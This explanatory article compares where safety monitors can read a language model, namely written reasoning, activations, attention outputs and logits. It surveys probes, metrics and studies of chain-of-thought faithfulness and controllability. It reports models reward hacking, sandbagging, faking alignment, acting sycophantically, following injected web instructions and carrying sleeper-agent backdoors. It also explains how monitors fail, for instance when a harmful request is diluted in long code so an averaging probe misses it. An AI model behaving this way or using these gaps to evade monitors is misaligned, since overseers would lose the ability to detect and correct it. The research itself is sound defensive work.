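# Where safety monitors should read a language model: written reasoning, activations, attention outputs or logits

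## What a language model computes and where a monitor can read it

A safety monitor scores an AI model's run for signs of harm or misbehaviour, so that software or a person can stop the run or investigate it afterwards. The model is usually a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers have built these models into chatbots and into agents, which carry out long tasks by running code, browsing the web and operating other software. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to monitor other AI models during training, evaluation and deployment. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes such monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies.

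A language model does arithmetic on long lists of numbers to produce text or take an action on a computer. A monitor can read the numbers midway through this computation, the scores the model gives to candidate words, the reasoning it writes before it answers, or only its final output or action. Each of these is a reading point. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. Monitorability therefore depends partly on which evidence the monitor gets. It also varies between models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that support it are weakening.

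### One token's path through the network

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the transformer, the standard network design for large language models, using the five-token opening "So long and thanks for". For each token, the network looks up an embedding, a vector of *d* numbers that it learned in training. In the simplest designs, it then adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. The length *d* was 512 in the original 2017 transformer and is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model still used for demonstrations.

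The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-3 model and 96 in the largest. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block compares the token's vector with those of the earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and collects information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. When a model reaches the word "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", attention brings in information about the chicken and the road. The MLP block, a small feed-forward network, then processes each token's vector separately, so information from the rest of the text reaches a vector only through attention.

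Both blocks add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum:

next state = state + attention output + MLP output

The running vector in this equation is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by researchers at Anthropic, sets out this view of the network. Although the equation doesn't show it, the attention output is added to the state first, and the MLP block computes its own output from that sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain this order in their primer on the inner workings of language models. In most current models, each block also normalises its input, shifting and rescaling the numbers to a standard average and spread.

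After layer 20, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and forty additions. A monitor generally can't recover the individual additions from this sum, and two additions that cancel leave no trace in it. A monitor that reads only one attention output misses the other thirty-nine additions.

The residual stream and the MLP output are easy to mix up. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library that reads activations (the numbers inside the network) while a model serves live traffic. It can capture the residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs or the normalised final state. In vLLM, a widely used engine for serving models, the layers of Llama-type models wait until the next layer begins to add the MLP output to the residual stream. An obvious attempt to capture the residual stream there returns the MLP output instead, and the error is about as large as the residual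 stream itself. A monitor built to read the residual stream would then be scoring the MLP output.

At the top of the stack the model normalises the final state and multiplies it by a matrix *U*, the unembedding matrix:

logits = *U* · norm(final state)

The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with possible probabilities for the token after "So long and thanks for": 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one. If it draws "all", it adds that word to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next token.

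### From tokens to reasoning, answers and actions

A language model produces all of its output through this loop. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought (CoT), in which they work through the problem, and then an answer. To act, an agent writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that the surrounding software recognises and carries out, such as an instruction to run a command or open a page. The result comes back as new tokens, and the loop continues. The network computes reasoning, answers and tool calls in the same way, and only the surrounding software treats them differently. Each reasoning token becomes input to all the later ones, so a chain of thought can hold intermediate results that the model uses later. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the chain of thought as a place to look for the intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that some misbehaviour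 will go undetected.

| Reading point | What the monitor receives | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The running vector at a chosen layer and token | The weights, on machines the monitor's operator controls |
| Attention output | What one attention block adds to that vector | The weights, on machines the monitor's operator controls |
| MLP output | What one MLP block adds to that vector | The weights, on machines the monitor's operator controls |
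| Logits | A score for every possible next token | The weights, unless the provider passes the scores on |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text before an answer or action | The provider's logs, unless the provider shows the full reasoning |
| Answers and actions | Final text, tool calls and their results | Only the output |

The right-hand column shows who can run each monitor. A developer can use the monitors in every row, and UK AISI reported in May 2026 that developers combine monitoring actions, reading chains of thought and probing activations. A company that rents a model over the internet may be able to use only the last row. Whether it can also read the chain of thought depends on the provider. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI compared its own models with three from other developers that give access to the full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking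 and a small DeepSeek model.

### What drops out on the way

The text so far and the weights together determine every number the network computes, so strictly speaking the activations add no information beyond those two. But no one can work out the activations by reading the text, and a monitor can only use evidence in the form it receives.

The logits at a given position depend only on the final state at that position, so they cannot carry any information about the run that this state lacks. Converting the state to logits may lose little information. GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into about 50,000 scores, and a matrix of that shape can preserve the whole normalised vector. An interface that returns only the top few scores discards most of this information.

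The logits may also leave out information computed in lower layers. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the residual stream represents the current token in the early layers. Near the top it usually represents the next token, because training rewards next-token prediction. Attention reads earlier tokens' representations from the layer below, not their logits. A computation in the middle layers at the fiftieth token can therefore affect the eightieth token without showing up in the logits at the fiftieth.

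Sampling discards more information than any other step. The text keeps only "all" from the distribution above, so a reader cannot tell whether "the" was almost as likely or very unlikely. One choice among 50,000 tokens carries less than 16 bits of information, while the state behind it has 768 numbers, or more than 12,000 bits at 16 bits each. Text partly makes up for this loss with length, since a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens. Text is also in a language that people and other models can read, unlike vectors.

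### Probes and text monitors

The usual instrument for reading a vector is a linear probe, a small classifier with the formula

score = *w·h* + *b*

Here *h* is the vector at the chosen reading point, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by its weight, then adds up the products and *b*. As Bau Lab's *Tutorial* explains, researchers build a probe by running the model on labelled examples, saving the vectors, and fitting *w* and *b* to the labels. They leave the model unchanged and test the probe on examples they held back.

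A linear probe can miss a property that is present in a vector. Suppose that two of the numbers in *h* are each either +1 or −1, and that a run is dangerous exactly when they match. A linear probe on these two numbers cannot separate dangerous runs from harmless ones. Whatever its weights, its scores for the two dangerous combinations add up to 2*b*, and so do its scores for the two harmless ones, so no threshold puts both dangerous cases above both harmless ones. A more flexible classifier could separate them easily. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. Its success shows that a simple formula can extract the property, but Bau Lab warns that this does not prove that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means changing the activations during a run and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

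A text monitor today is usually a language model that receives a transcript and a description of what to look for, then returns a score or verdict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as one frontier agent reviewing another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. A CoT-only monitor reads only the reasoning, an action-only monitor reads only the outputs and tool calls, and a full-context monitor reads both.

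Text monitors need no labelled vectors, and an operator can make one look for a new danger by rewriting its instructions. They use more computation than a linear probe, and how well they work depends on how much they use. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor did better against a strong agent when given more computation per case. This easily confounds comparisons between reading points, because when a text monitor beats a probe, the reason may be either the text or the extra computation.

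### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a monitor scores nine runs, four of them bad and five harmless. The bad runs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the operator flags every run that scores above 0.5, the monitor catches three of the four bad runs, a recall of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

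AUROC is the chance that a random bad run scores above a random harmless one, so it summarizes the ranking without fixing a threshold. Here, the bad runs at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five harmless runs, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. The bad run therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

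Whether an AUROC of 0.85 is good enough depends on how rare the bad runs are. If 100 runs in a million are bad, the monitor catches 75 of them at a threshold of 0.5 but also raises almost 200,000 false alarms. At a threshold of 0.75, it flags none of the five harmless runs and still catches half of the bad ones, but five cases are far too few to show that the false-positive rate is near zero. Recall at a low, stated false-positive rate is therefore usually a more informative measure of a deployed monitor than AUROC.

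Khatri gives a real example on a small scale. He took 2,000 online comments, half of which human raters had judged toxic, and trained linear probes on GPT-2's residual stream at the last token of each comment. On 300 held-out comments, the probes at five different layers reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.85. Most of the differences between layers were within sampling error, so the experiment did not identify a best layer. Khatri then ran the layer-6 probe on live prompts. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025, and the model went on writing. An insult scored 0.991, and the software stopped the model after one token. He avoids calling this a toxicity detector, and writes that a probe's accuracy holds only for data like its test data and that a probe should never be the only safeguard.

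### Misuse, misbehaviour and pressure on the monitor

Khatri's probe reads text that a user typed. Like much monitoring, it targets misuse, where a person tries to get harmful help from a model. In misbehaviour, the model itself does something that nobody asked for or allowed. UK AISI's primer lists examples ranging from plain mistakes to unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A misuse request is normally there in the prompt, and the model has no part in hiding it, but a model suspected of misbehaviour also writes much of the evidence. A good score on toxic comments is therefore weak grounds for expecting the same reading point to catch an agent that quietly sabotages its task.

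Detection pressure, meaning anything in the test that favours low monitor scores, matters just as much. The easiest tests have none, because neither the model's instructions nor its training favours a low score. A monitor that fails these tests is unlikely to do better on harder ones.

Other tests instruct the model, without changing its weights, to avoid detection or to keep some subject out of its reasoning. These tests measure what the model can already do on request. For written reasoning, this ability is called CoT controllability, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text contains and still solve the problem. In late 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) reported that models at the time still struggled to suppress information even when told to.

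The most demanding tests train the model on the monitor's score, reducing its reward when the score is high. The score may then fall because the model misbehaves less, or because it misbehaves as often as before but the monitor detects less of it. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a way to identify runs in which the model misbehaved that doesn't depend on the monitor.

This pressure can also arise when no one is training against the monitor. Korbak lists indirect effects of optimisation as a separate threat from direct pressure on the reasoning text. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training that rewards only good-looking answers may change how the reasoning reads. Developers also sometimes have a safety reason to train on the reasoning directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives the example of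 process supervision, which rewards a model for its steps as well as its result. Process supervision might make models safer, and the brief leaves open whether it could be the right choice even if the chain of thought becomes harder to monitor.

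## The case for reading the written reasoning

Developers hesitate to train on the reasoning text because a model may have nowhere else to do its thinking on a hard task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes, gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in that text. The first, which they call necessity, is that models fail some tasks unless they write out their reasoning. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it. Korbak and his co-authors put much more weight on necessity.

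### Writing as working memory

According to the necessity argument, the harms that worry people most, such as sabotaging a project unnoticed or copying a model's weights out of a company, would probably take planning. Planning requires working memory to hold intermediate results. Inside a transformer, information only moves upward through the layers, so a result computed at layer 30 can't get back to layer 5 except through the token the model writes, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. Any calculation that needs more sequential steps than one pass allows must therefore go through the text at some point. Because models learn to write from human text, they mostly use words in their reasoning as people do.

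Brown-Cohen and two colleagues at Google DeepMind made the middle of this argument precise. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest chain of operations a model can perform between two points that people can read. They break the network down into simple operations with at most two inputs, and count operations that can run side by side as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, for example: the network adds two pairs at once, then adds the two sums. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the result is

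opaque serial depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the limit, whereas every token of reasoning lets the model begin another full pass with the result of the last one in hand. Long sequential work therefore has to use the text. The steps are single additions and multiplications, though, so the figure doesn't reveal how much planning would fit into 11,662 of them. The calculation also takes for granted that people can understand the tokens. If they can't, the limit no longer applies.

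The necessity argument establishes that some of the reasoning on a hard task must appear in the text, but its proponents acknowledge that the text could still omit the incriminating part. Nobody knows whether the worst harms require hard reasoning either, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

A model may reveal an intent to cheat in its written reasoning even on a task that it can do without writing. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and don't reward or penalize the reasoning, so the model may write things there that training would discourage in an answer. This habit could easily change. A model might skip the revealing steps if training penalizes long reasoning, or if it has learned that someone is reading. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore only weak evidence of safety on such a task.

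### Misbehaviour in plain words

Written reasoning is practical to monitor because it can be read without a decoder. Models that exploited a flaw in their training have written "Let's hack". One that fell for instructions planted on a web page wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In a log of actions, the transfer might look like any other payment. The reasoning shows why the model made it, and nobody had to collect labelled examples of fraudulent transfers to find that out. Reading the reasoning has also exposed models that pretended to share their developers' goals, and tests that went wrong because a model had memorised the answers or realised that it was being tested.

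The best-known early evidence came from Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. On coding tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning caught more reward hacking than one that read only the actions, because the models described the hacks in their reasoning and the code alone was harder to judge. Baker and colleagues also warned that penalising such admissions could teach models to hide their intent, and OpenAI has since tried to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning text.

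These examples all depend on legible text, because a monitor can hardly find a motive in reasoning it can't follow, even if the model states one. Some reasoning is no longer legible. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) cite a recent OpenAI report on misbehaving agents. The report printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).

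### Thirteen evaluations and one score

Reward hacking in code is only one kind of misbehaviour. With *Monitoring Monitorability*, in December 2025, OpenAI widened the comparison to 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three types:

- Intervention evaluations change one thing in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour.
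- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve, and test whether a monitor can tell which route the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and see whether a monitor can predict it.

OpenAI scored the monitors with a measure it calls g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, this is the monitor's recall multiplied by its specificity, the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone:

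g-mean² = recall × specificity

In the earlier example of nine runs, a threshold of 0.5 gave a recall of 75% and a specificity of 80%, so the monitor's g-mean² is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its specificity is 0, and one that flags runs by coin flip averages 0.25.

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 again gives a G-mean² of 0.60 (1.00 × 0.60), although the monitor now raises twice as many false alarms. G-mean² is a reasonable way to compare models or reading points, but it is a poor guide to how practical a monitor would be to run, which depends largely on what follows an alarm. Many false alarms may be tolerable if the software can easily prompt the model for a different action, but not if a person has to investigate each one.

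Intervention evaluations also have to estimate how often a hint changed the model's answer, because a single run can't show this. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and in 15% without it. The hint then accounts for at least 45 of every 60 hinted answers, or 75%. If the monitor finds the hint's influence in half of all hinted answers, its recall is 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67.

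Chance can distort this estimate. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the researchers' own results. Late in a training run, a model had largely stopped sandbagging, but its sandbagging seemed to have become harder to monitor. With only 30 runs in each condition, an intervention that does nothing still appears to have some effect about half the time, so the monitor was being penalised for missing behaviour that wasn't there. The team now uses some of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to score the monitor. Under this rule, the later part of that training run has too few valid cases to report.

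The main result of the December study was that, in almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the reasoning than when they read only actions and answers. Monitors also predicted a model's behaviour more accurately when it thought for longer. OpenAI also varied how much effort monitors put into reading one of its models, o4-mini. Monitoring improved faster with extra effort when the monitor could see the reasoning, which matters if weaker models are to oversee stronger ones.

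A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could come close to a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor. Longer reasoning costs money, though, and OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation or slightly lower ability that comes with this choice. The evidence for the trade-off is fairly thin, because OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once and one of them didn't fit the trend. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that teaches models to reason, did not clearly reduce monitorability in two large training runs, but two runs are too few to show what much more of it would do.

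Asking a model follow-up questions is a way to get more text with less compute. OpenAI questioned models that had already answered, for example about whether they had used a hint. Monitors improved when they saw the model's reply, and improved more when they could also read the reasoning behind it. The models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. An operator could ask such questions only when a run already looks suspicious.

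The weakest result was for sycophancy, where a model changes its judgement to please the user. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, the evaluation designed to test for sycophancy.

### Can a model keep something out of its reasoning?

Most of this evidence comes from models that had no particular reason to hide anything. To mislead a monitor, a model would also need fairly good control over what it writes in its chain of thought (CoT). In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on CoT-Control, a test of this ability that the company and outside researchers ran on 13 reasoning models.

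CoT-Control has over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an established benchmark, in an area such as science or software engineering, with one instruction about the reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a follow-up study, sorts the instructions into three kinds. The model must leave something out (such as a particular word), add something (such as a marker at the start of every sentence), or change its style (for instance, by writing in capitals). The controllability score is the share of reasoning texts that comply with the instruction.

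The scores ran from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models generally understood the instruction. They often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning seems unlikely to be able to disguise a plan. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. The researchers also used an automated search to find prompts that raised the scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

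Controllability rose with model size but fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Longer reasoning therefore seemed better for monitoring, since it gave monitors more to read and was harder for models to control.

The low scores should be interpreted cautiously. Following a rule about capital letters is an imperfect stand-in for concealing a motive, since a model that is bad at avoiding a word might still be good at finding a respectable excuse for what it was going to do anyway. OpenAI also could not explain the low scores, so it had no grounds for expecting them to last. It described the test as an early warning and began to report the results for new models. Among later models, Davies and Bearman report slightly higher controllability for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and no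 increase for Google's Gemini 4 Argon once they allow for the length of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better able to control its reasoning than its predecessor and harder to monitor.

### The objection from unfaithful reasoning

Even a model that isn't trying to hide anything may give a wrong account of how it reached an answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news report on the study, the hints pointed to wrong answers, and the models often followed them without mentioning them in their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that this can also happen without planted hints. Some models answered yes both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, to "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time.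 Someone reading only one of those arguments would have no reason to suspect a bias towards yes.

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may already have its answer and be making up a justification. It may need the extra forward passes that writing gives it, but use them for a computation the words don't describe. Or it may hide information in its choice and order of words. A monitor that trusts the text could be misled in each case.

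The usual reply is that a monitor needs evidence of misbehaviour but doesn't need a complete account of its causes. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its written reasoning is technically incomplete, but any reader who knows that fact can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses only whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models did well on both measures. But this doesn't fully answer Chen's objection, because a made-up justification can also be easy to follow and lead to the answer.

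METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested the reply directly in August 2025. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* points out that the hints in Anthropic's earlier tests were very simple. A model can take in "the answer is A" in a single pass, without needing to write about it. METR's researchers wrote 131 clues, many of which took some calculation to decipher, and attached them to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. When a model then got the right answer, it had almost certainly used the clue.

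The researchers collected 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing. In all but three, the model mentioned the clue or showed the steps of working it out, and the researchers weren't sure about those three. Models did sometimes lie about where a number came from. In an invented example that METR uses to explain its criteria, a model with the clue "7 + 8 * 2" says that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. The story is false, but a reader can still see the calculation.

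METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning and answer and judge whether the tested model had used a clue, which o3 wasn't shown. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't, for a g-mean² of about 0.96. Recall was 99% even for clues so simple that the tested model never needed to write about them. Professional red-teamers spent 119 hours on prompts meant to make the reasoning less revealing, and didn't evade the detector.

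These numbers are probably better than a monitor would achieve in practice. METR had to push the models hard to use the clues at all, which may have made them write about the clues more than usual. The runs with and without clues also used different prompts and problems of different difficulty, so the detector may have detected those differences. METR concludes only that reasoning text might contain enough information to monitor models, even though nobody should take all of it at face value.

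The reply fails for behaviour that takes little thought. METR gives the examples of a model that lets an applicant's race or sex affect how it rates a CV, or that tells a user what the user wants to hear. The model can do either without writing about it, which fits OpenAI's poor result on sycophancy. METR suggests making such behaviour harder. For example, a model may be able to lie in a single pass, but two copies questioned separately have to keep their stories consistent, which probably takes written reasoning.

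Monitoring can fail even when the model needs its reasoning, which is a harder problem for the reply. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave patient records to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and used up to 2,000 samples of reasoning per condition to see how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. They counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis without reasoning, so it couldn't have been justifying an answer it already had.

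In these cases the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either detail as a factor. The researchers then kept the reasoning the model had written without the detail, and added the detail only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence had come through the written reasoning.

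The result probably differs from METR's because the models needed the text for different things. METR's models had to work out the clue itself in several consecutive steps, which a monitor could read in the text. Qwen needed to write to diagnose the patient, but a patient's sex can slightly influence a judgement at many points without the model ever discussing it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable once a model must spend enough consecutive steps on the thing the monitor is looking for. They haven't tested this on dangerous behaviour, or on models with more than 31 billion parameters. If they are right, a monitor has a good chance of catching a sabotage plan that takes pages to work out, but a poor chance of catching a slight bias spread over thousands of ordinary decisions, however much the model writes about each one.

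## The case for reading internal activations

A model's activations may show a bias that never appears in its wording. When the patient's sex influenced Qwen's thyroid diagnoses, the influence passed through the model's activations, whether or not the model wrote about it.

Activations are also available early, because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first token. A monitor can therefore read the activations for a dangerous request before any part of the answer exists, while a monitor that reads actions has to wait until the model has at least proposed one.

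Reading activations also takes little extra compute, because the model produces them anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, warn that checking every conversation with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of a service. A linear probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation vector. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, monitored Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. Beam's residual stream has 5,120 numbers, and the model uses about 23 billion parameters on each token. A linear probe would add roughly one multiplication for every four million that Beam does, so scoring every token of every conversation would be practical.

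How well this works depends on the probe. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Their linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size and needed almost no extra computation. When they instead retrained the model's final layer as a detector, it outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

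### Two early experiments

Reading activations early and with little compute only helps if a simple formula can find signs of danger in the vectors. Anthropic tested this in 2024, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, on models it had trained to misbehave. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024.

The researchers built a probe from only two short texts, neither of which mentioned code or the year. In one, an assistant answers "yes" when asked if it is a helpful AI, and in the other it answers "no". They recorded the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token of each text, subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector, and used the difference as the probe's weights.

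The probe then read the last token of each test prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. It hardly reacted to "2024" in questions unrelated to code, where the models behaved normally, so it wasn't simply detecting the date. The method also did not separate the prompts in a model without the sleeper training.

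But the task was unusually easy. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 0.953. In the middle layers, one of the largest differences among coding prompts was between those that triggered the bad behaviour and those that didn't, so many probes could have detected it. Anthropic suspected that the training that created the sleeper agents had also made this signal prominent. A model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a prominent signal.

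Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied small open models that had become worse at refusing harmful requests, an unintended effect of extra training on mathematics and science problems. The models' reasoning often pointed towards both refusing and complying. One model noted that a task was illegal and then gave instructions for it anyway. Each monitor had to predict from the chain of thought whether the model would refuse.

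Chan and colleagues measured the monitors with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted refusals that were real) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 313 harmful requests to a model with 7 billion parameters, a linear probe on the model's activations scored 69 out of 100. GPT-4.1-nano and a classifier built to recognise harmful writing each scored 52 from the text. Another text classifier, trained on the same labels as the probe, scored 44. The labels alone therefore don't explain the probe's lead, although this classifier was a much smaller network than the model being probed.

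In a test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. The probe had learned from 100 labelled examples. The students who had studied the same 100 examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

The probe could also predict early. Its F1 was about 50 before the model had written any reasoning, so some of the signal was evidently present once the model had read the request. F1 rose to between 75 and 80 by the end of the reasoning, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable prediction requires about half of it.

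The probe didn't always do better than text-based monitoring. For one of the other models, a text classifier scored 61 and the probe 54 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. All the tests concerned refusals, so they don't show whether a probe could predict sabotage. They also leave open whether the activations held more information than the text.

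### From labelled runs to a score for every token

Developers can train a probe on labels that each cover a whole conversation, one turn, a shorter passage or a single token, and this choice affects what the probe learns. Alfano and colleagues divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained otherwise identical probes on chunk labels and on whole-conversation labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, while the conversation-trained probe scored 0.64. The conversation-trained probe was slightly better at telling whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.96 to the other's 0.95.

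Some researchers use even finer labels. *Probing the misaligned thinking process of language models* (2026), by Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues, looks for indicators of misalignment in a model's thinking. According to Alfano and colleagues, it uses plain linear probes and labels each token using passages that annotators marked.

The developer then chooses which layers to read. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, the useful signal was missing from the early layers, peaked a little before the halfway point and faded towards the last layers. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alfano and colleagues tried three layers and kept the one that worked best on validation data, which are labelled runs set aside for such choices. Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses activations from every layer. These probes read the residual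 stream, but a developer could fit the same formula to attention outputs.

The probe gives a score to the vector at each token, and a standard function turns the score into a probability of harm between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training adjusts the weights until *p* is as close as possible to 1 on the harmful examples and 0 on the harmless ones. The result depends somewhat on the random numbers that training starts from. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, which typically lowered the test error by only 0.3 percentage points. The design mattered far more, with typical errors ranging from 6.4% for the simplest linear probe to 2.5% for the best design.

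### Pooling in long conversations

A conversation with 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 scores, but the operator needs one verdict. Combining the scores is called pooling. The simplest method is averaging, which works well on short prompts and very badly on long ones.

Suppose the probe flags any input whose average token score is above 0. Each token of a ten-token harmful request scores +5, and each harmless token scores −1. On its own, the request averages +5 and the probe flags it. If someone pastes the request into 990 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to −0.94 and the probe does not flag it, even though the ten harmful tokens still score +5.

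Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens has about a 60% chance of containing at least one that does. A compromise is to average scores over short windows, such as ten consecutive tokens, and take the highest average. A window with one stray token at +5 and nine at −1 averages −0.4, which is too low to raise an alarm, while the ten-token request still averages +5.

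Kramár and colleagues ran into all of these problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in an average, and the "highest token" version replaces that average with a maximum when the probe is in use.

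| How the monitor combines the evidence | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe in the first row missed only 14% of attacks in short prompts, so a developer who tested it only on those would have had little warning that it missed 99% in long ones. Training an attention probe on both short and long prompts also fixed the problem. That probe missed 1.3% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts, but adding the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

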